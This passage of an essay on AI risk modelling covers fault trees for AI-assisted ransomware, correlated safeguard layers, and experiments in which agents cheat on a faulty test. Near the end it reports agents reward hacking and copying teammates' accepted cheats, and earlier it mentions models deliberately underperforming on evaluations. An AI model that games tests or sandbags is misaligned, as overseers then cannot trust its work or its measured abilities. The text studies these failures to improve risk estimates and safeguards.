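Their main finding is that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards. Training usually minimises the average error, which can allow more mistakes in rare situations in exchange for fewer in common ones. They therefore propose that engineers divide the operating conditions into scenarios, set an accuracy target for each based on the harm errors could cause, and collect training data to meet those targets. A separate team would specify and collect the test data. When something new comes up in use, engineers would add it to the data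 and retrain the system.

This is similar to Wiesbrock's approach of splitting up the situations instead of the network, and it has the same difficulty with situations nobody has listed. Engineers also have to repeat the old tests after each round of retraining, as with any fine-tuning. The committee combines this approach with safeguards outside the network because it doesn't expect learned components ever to be perfect.

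The committee's work covers physical systems such as cars, medical robots and power grids, as they stood at the end of 2024. It excludes purely digital systems such as chatbots, though the committee acknowledged that their failure or misuse can also cause harm.

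## General-purpose models: steps, safeguards and teams of agents

The National Academies left chatbots out of their study, but regulators increasingly want estimates of the risks from general-purpose models, which can converse, write programs and operate other software. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that the European Union's code of practice asks developers of the most advanced models for "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define the term. Some researchers have responded by adapting fault trees and related methods from older industries.

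### A ransomware attack in eleven steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines a scenario by who attacks, whom they attack and how. The expected harm per year from each scenario is the product of four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. To estimate the probability of success, the researchers break the harmful event down into the steps it requires, much as in a fault tree. The steps go under an AND gate because the attack fails if any step fails.

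A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, a criminal group of about ten people attacks a firm with 75 to 250 employees, steals its data, locks its computers and demands a ransom.

The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers try to do into 14 "tactics". The researchers keep a tactic only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. They keep eleven: reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, execution, privilege escalation, discovery, lateral movement, collection, command and control, exfiltration, and impact. They leave out persistence because an attack can succeed without it. They also leave out defence evasion and credential access because these overlap with other steps, and counting the same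 obstacle twice would make attacks look harder than they are.

They estimate that, without help from AI, about 10 groups carry out this kind of attack, each making about 200 attempts a year, and that about 10% of attempts succeed. That comes to about 200 successful attacks a year.

These steps divide up events in the world, not the model. An analyst doesn't need to know what any neuron or attention head does, because the model affects the calculation only through its test scores, which change the probabilities of the steps. Splitting a train's obstacles into those met in daylight and those met in the dark also avoids the need for internal parts. The weakness in both cases is that someone has to list the scenarios. Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method, and they chose their nine scenarios partly because similar attacks had happened before. For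 simplicity, they also assume that attackers have no routes to success beyond those in their risk model.

### Where the probabilities come from

The starting figures, which describe attacks without AI, come from crime statistics, security companies' reports and expert review. Some of these figures are also products. For example, the researchers estimate the number of groups at about 10 by multiplying 200 groups of the right size by the share that attack firms like this one (40%), the share that both steal and lock data (40%), and the share that get in by the route in the scenario (29%). The share that steal and lock data comes from ransomware attacks in general, so the calculation assumes that groups attacking small firms choose this kind of extortion as often as other groups do.

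To find out whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers, Murray and colleagues took a set of twelve probabilities, changed three of them and wrote false reasons to match. They then gave the whole set to a cybersecurity expert:

| Step | Original estimate | False estimate | Expert's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, maybe 60% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 90% | A little high |
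| Collection | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle for the attacker |

The expert questioned all three, but this was easier than an ordinary review because the researchers had warned that the set might contain false values. The test also shows how rough the estimates are. The original range for execution was 20% to 90%, with a note that the source material was weak.

Small errors in the probability assigned to each step matter when there are many steps. The companion report treats the first two of the eleven steps as almost certain to succeed, so the other nine must average about 77% to give 10% overall. If reviewers put each of the nine at 85% instead, the overall probability would be 23%.

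The researchers then estimated how much a model would help the attackers. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they invited took part. Each expert estimated ten quantities five times, each time assuming that the attackers had a model that could just manage one of five test tasks of increasing difficulty. The experts then revised their 50 estimates each after a group discussion.

This took too long to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so a language model made those estimates by playing five experts with different backgrounds. In the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts disagreed less with one another than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues accept that this may reflect a lack of diversity, which seems likely because a language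 model's repeated answers to one question add little to the first.

### Four steps at 30%

The method doesn't simply multiply separate probabilities. It starts from the exact rule for a series of steps,

$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}),$$

in which the probability of each step $s_i$ assumes that all the earlier steps succeeded. In practice, the researchers ask experts to assume only that the previous step succeeded. They argue that this gives the same result because the attack fails if any step fails.

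A simpler example shows when that is true. Suppose a fraudster who speaks no Danish wants to sell a non-existent holiday flat to someone in Denmark. A language model has to write the advertisement, answer the buyer's questions, agree a price and draw up a contract, all in convincing Danish. Each step works 30% of the time, averaged over the models the fraudster might use.

| What the steps have in common | All four succeed |
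|---|---|
| Nothing, so they are independent | 0.81% |
| One model in four writes good Danish and manages each step 90% of the time, while the others manage 10% | 16% |
| The quality of the model's Danish decides every step | 30% |

If the four steps are independent, the probability that a fraudster succeeds at all of them is 0.3⁴ = 0.0081. If one property of the model decides all four, a fraudster who succeeds at the first step will also succeed at the other three, so the probability is 0.3, about 37 times as high.

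In the middle row, the first success is evidence that the fraudster has the good model, so the correct probabilities for the four steps are 30%, 70%, 87% and 90%. An expert who considers only the previous step would estimate 70% for each of the last three, which makes the probability of all four succeeding 10% instead of 16%. This shortcut is exact when the results of earlier steps add no useful information to the result of the previous one. That is true if the steps are independent or if one property decides them all, but not in the middle row.

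Murray and colleagues also make each probability depend on the model's test score, which is a good way to deal with a shared cause if the test measures the right property. For example, if the analyst knows that the model writes good Danish, the remaining failures may be close to independent. A score on programming tasks would be less informative. The researchers acknowledge that their two benchmarks, which both consist of computer-security tasks, don't cover skills such as deceiving people.

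They handle some other kinds of dependence well. An optimistic expert may be too optimistic about every step, so each run of the simulation takes all its values from one expert. But they don't model the link between the success rate and the number of attackers, even though easier attacks would probably attract more groups.

Test scores that understate a model's ability are another shared cause, affecting all the scenarios. If testers don't get the model to show its full ability, or if it deliberately does badly, every estimate that relies on those scores will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that including this possibility would affect the results more than any other quantity in their models.

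### What the workshop didn't settle

Jackson and colleagues' paper, published in September 2026, draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It finds that most current risk models assume independent parameters, an assumption that "is rarely justified" because an AI model that is good at one step of an attack will probably be good at others.

Modeling the dependence is the obvious remedy, but it may require a separate estimate for each pair of parameters. Five parameters form 10 pairs, and ten form 45. The estimates may be so uncertain that adding them does more harm than good. Jackson and colleagues see this as a reason to use fewer parameters.

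The participants disagreed about how much detail a risk model needs. Adding steps to the model can show where a safeguard would help most, but some participants doubted that the available data justify the extra complexity, which can make results look more accurate than they are. The field also has not agreed on whether to use fault trees, Bayesian networks or other structures.

Workshop participants were also divided over the use of simulated experts. Some worried that the approach is new and untested, but interest in assessing it was strong because so few people understand both AI and the relevant kind of attack. Jackson and colleagues add that using language models to estimate the risks of language models is partly circular.

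Some participants wanted AI developers to build the basic version of the models and outsiders to check it. Participants disagreed on how often to update a model, but most thought updates should follow new evidence, not just a fixed schedule.

They also did not settle how to validate a model of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. One partial check is to test a single step, for example by measuring how much a language model helps novices with a task, and compare the result with the estimate. Without better validation, these risk models are more useful for comparing safeguards than for showing that a system is safe. They also cover only some possible scenarios, so many of their totals are probably lower bounds.

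The participants came closest to agreement on using several models instead of one. If models with different assumptions rank the safeguards in the same order, a decision-maker can have more confidence in the ranking, even if the estimated damages differ. But the models have to differ in whether they treat the steps as independent. If they all do, they may agree and still be wrong.

### Safeguards that share a model

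The same arithmetic applies to safeguards, where an analyst multiplies together each layer's probability of failure. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues for using several layers, called defence in depth, because no single safety technique is dependable enough alone. It also cites OpenAI, which lists defence in depth among its core principles, and the researcher Neel Nanda, who sees the study of models' internals as one layer among several. If three layers each failed 1 time in 10, and failed independently, all three would fail only 1 time in 1,000.

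Steps and safeguards may not fail independently if the same model, or a closely related one, does the work, checks it and explains it. Suppose a hospital's model gives the wrong dose in 1 answer in 100. A second copy of the model checks each answer, and a third writes an explanation that a pharmacist uses to look for mistakes. The second copy and the pharmacist each miss 1 wrong dose in 10. If their misses are independent, a wrong dose reaches a patient in 1 answer in 10,000.

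But the model may have learned some wrong doses from an unreliable source. In those cases it will give the wrong dose, approve it and explain it convincingly. If these cases make up a tenth of the wrong answers and are the only ones either layer misses, the first layer removes nine tenths of the errors, the second removes none of the rest, and a wrong dose reaches a patient in 1 answer in 1,000.

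*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues against counting such layers separately when generative models write, defend and test the same software. A model tends not to detect or test for the flaws it tends to introduce. The paper compares this with the 27 student programs, whose writers had only a similar education in common. It also cites evidence that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it.

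However, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives this explanation less support than its authors expected. It tested several safeguards built around one language model and found that they tended to fail on the same cases. But 71% of the association came from how difficult each case was, rather than from the shared model, and the rest was too small to distinguish from variation between repeated tests.

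This doesn't rule out the shared model as a cause either. The study measured difficulty by how the same model behaved without safeguards, so a case might be difficult only for that model. To find out, researchers would have to change the model and keep the safeguards the same, which the authors acknowledge they didn't do.

To use a fault tree, an analyst needs only the share of cases that both layers miss, whether the cause is difficult cases or a shared blind spot. The remedy depends on the cause, though, because checking with a different model will help with a shared blind spot but probably not with cases that are difficult for every model.

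Designers can also combine different kinds of checks. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) examines whether hand-written rules and language models fail independently when both check an AI agent's actions. Rules share no training data with a model, which is one reason to expect them to fail differently. Engineers should still test the layers together, in line with the paper's title, and count how often they all miss the same case. Using models from different companies does not by itself justify multiplying their miss rates, because their errors on test questions are also correlated.

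### When agents see each other's work

In all these examples, the shared cause exists before the system starts running. When AI agents work in teams, one agent's failure can also cause the next one's. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents. (Preregistered means that the design and predictions were on record before each experiment began.)

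Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests required a wrong answer. The instructions prohibited cheating, such as writing code that simply returned the answer the test required. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or stop and report the problem.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions and whether the automatic check had accepted them. Among agents who saw a cheating submission that the check had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

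Suppose four agents work one after another and each can see the first agent's work. If they behaved as they do alone, each would cheat 7% of the time, and all four would cheat in 0.07⁴ of cases, or about 1 in 42,000. Now suppose that whenever the first agent cheats, its program is accepted and each of the others then cheats with a probability of 94%. All four would then cheat in 0.07 × 0.94³ of cases, or about 1 in 17.

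Testing each agent separately can't reveal this. Engineers can find the dependence between two image networks by running both on the same pictures and comparing their errors, because the dependence is already in the networks and the pictures. But two agents that have never seen each other's work may cheat on different problems, and their separate records won't show what happens when they share a file. The two components that share a load in Tolo and Andrews's fault tree depend on each other in a similar way.

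The 94% compares agents whose teammates happened to cheat with agents whose teammates didn't, so the two groups may have faced different problems. The experiments in which Vaid controlled the record are stronger evidence. Adding a single accepted cheat to an otherwise honest record raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96% for one model, from 9% to 86% for another and from 17% to 58% for a third. The first model's 44% was high because the agents had been told that the system accepted any program that passed the visible tests. In a separate experiment, being told this was enough by itself to make many lone agents cheat.

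In one experiment, a reviewer using the same model as the workers approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which shows that a model can catch violations in work done by the same model. But rejecting a cheat didn't stop it from spreading. Of the workers who then saw the cheat in the record, almost always marked as rejected, 34% cheated too. A fault tree that treated the reviewer only as a filter would miss this effect, because other agents could still copy the rejected work.

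Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Vaid set one agent in each network to cheat in every round and 64 to be honest. The share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12% were cheating after three rounds.

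The timing of a warning mattered. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted. Vaid therefore suggests that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the work is accepted.

These rates may not apply to other systems. Most of the agents used the same model, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and the researcher usually planted the first cheat. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. An analyst would therefore have to measure the dependence again for each model and each way of connecting the agents.
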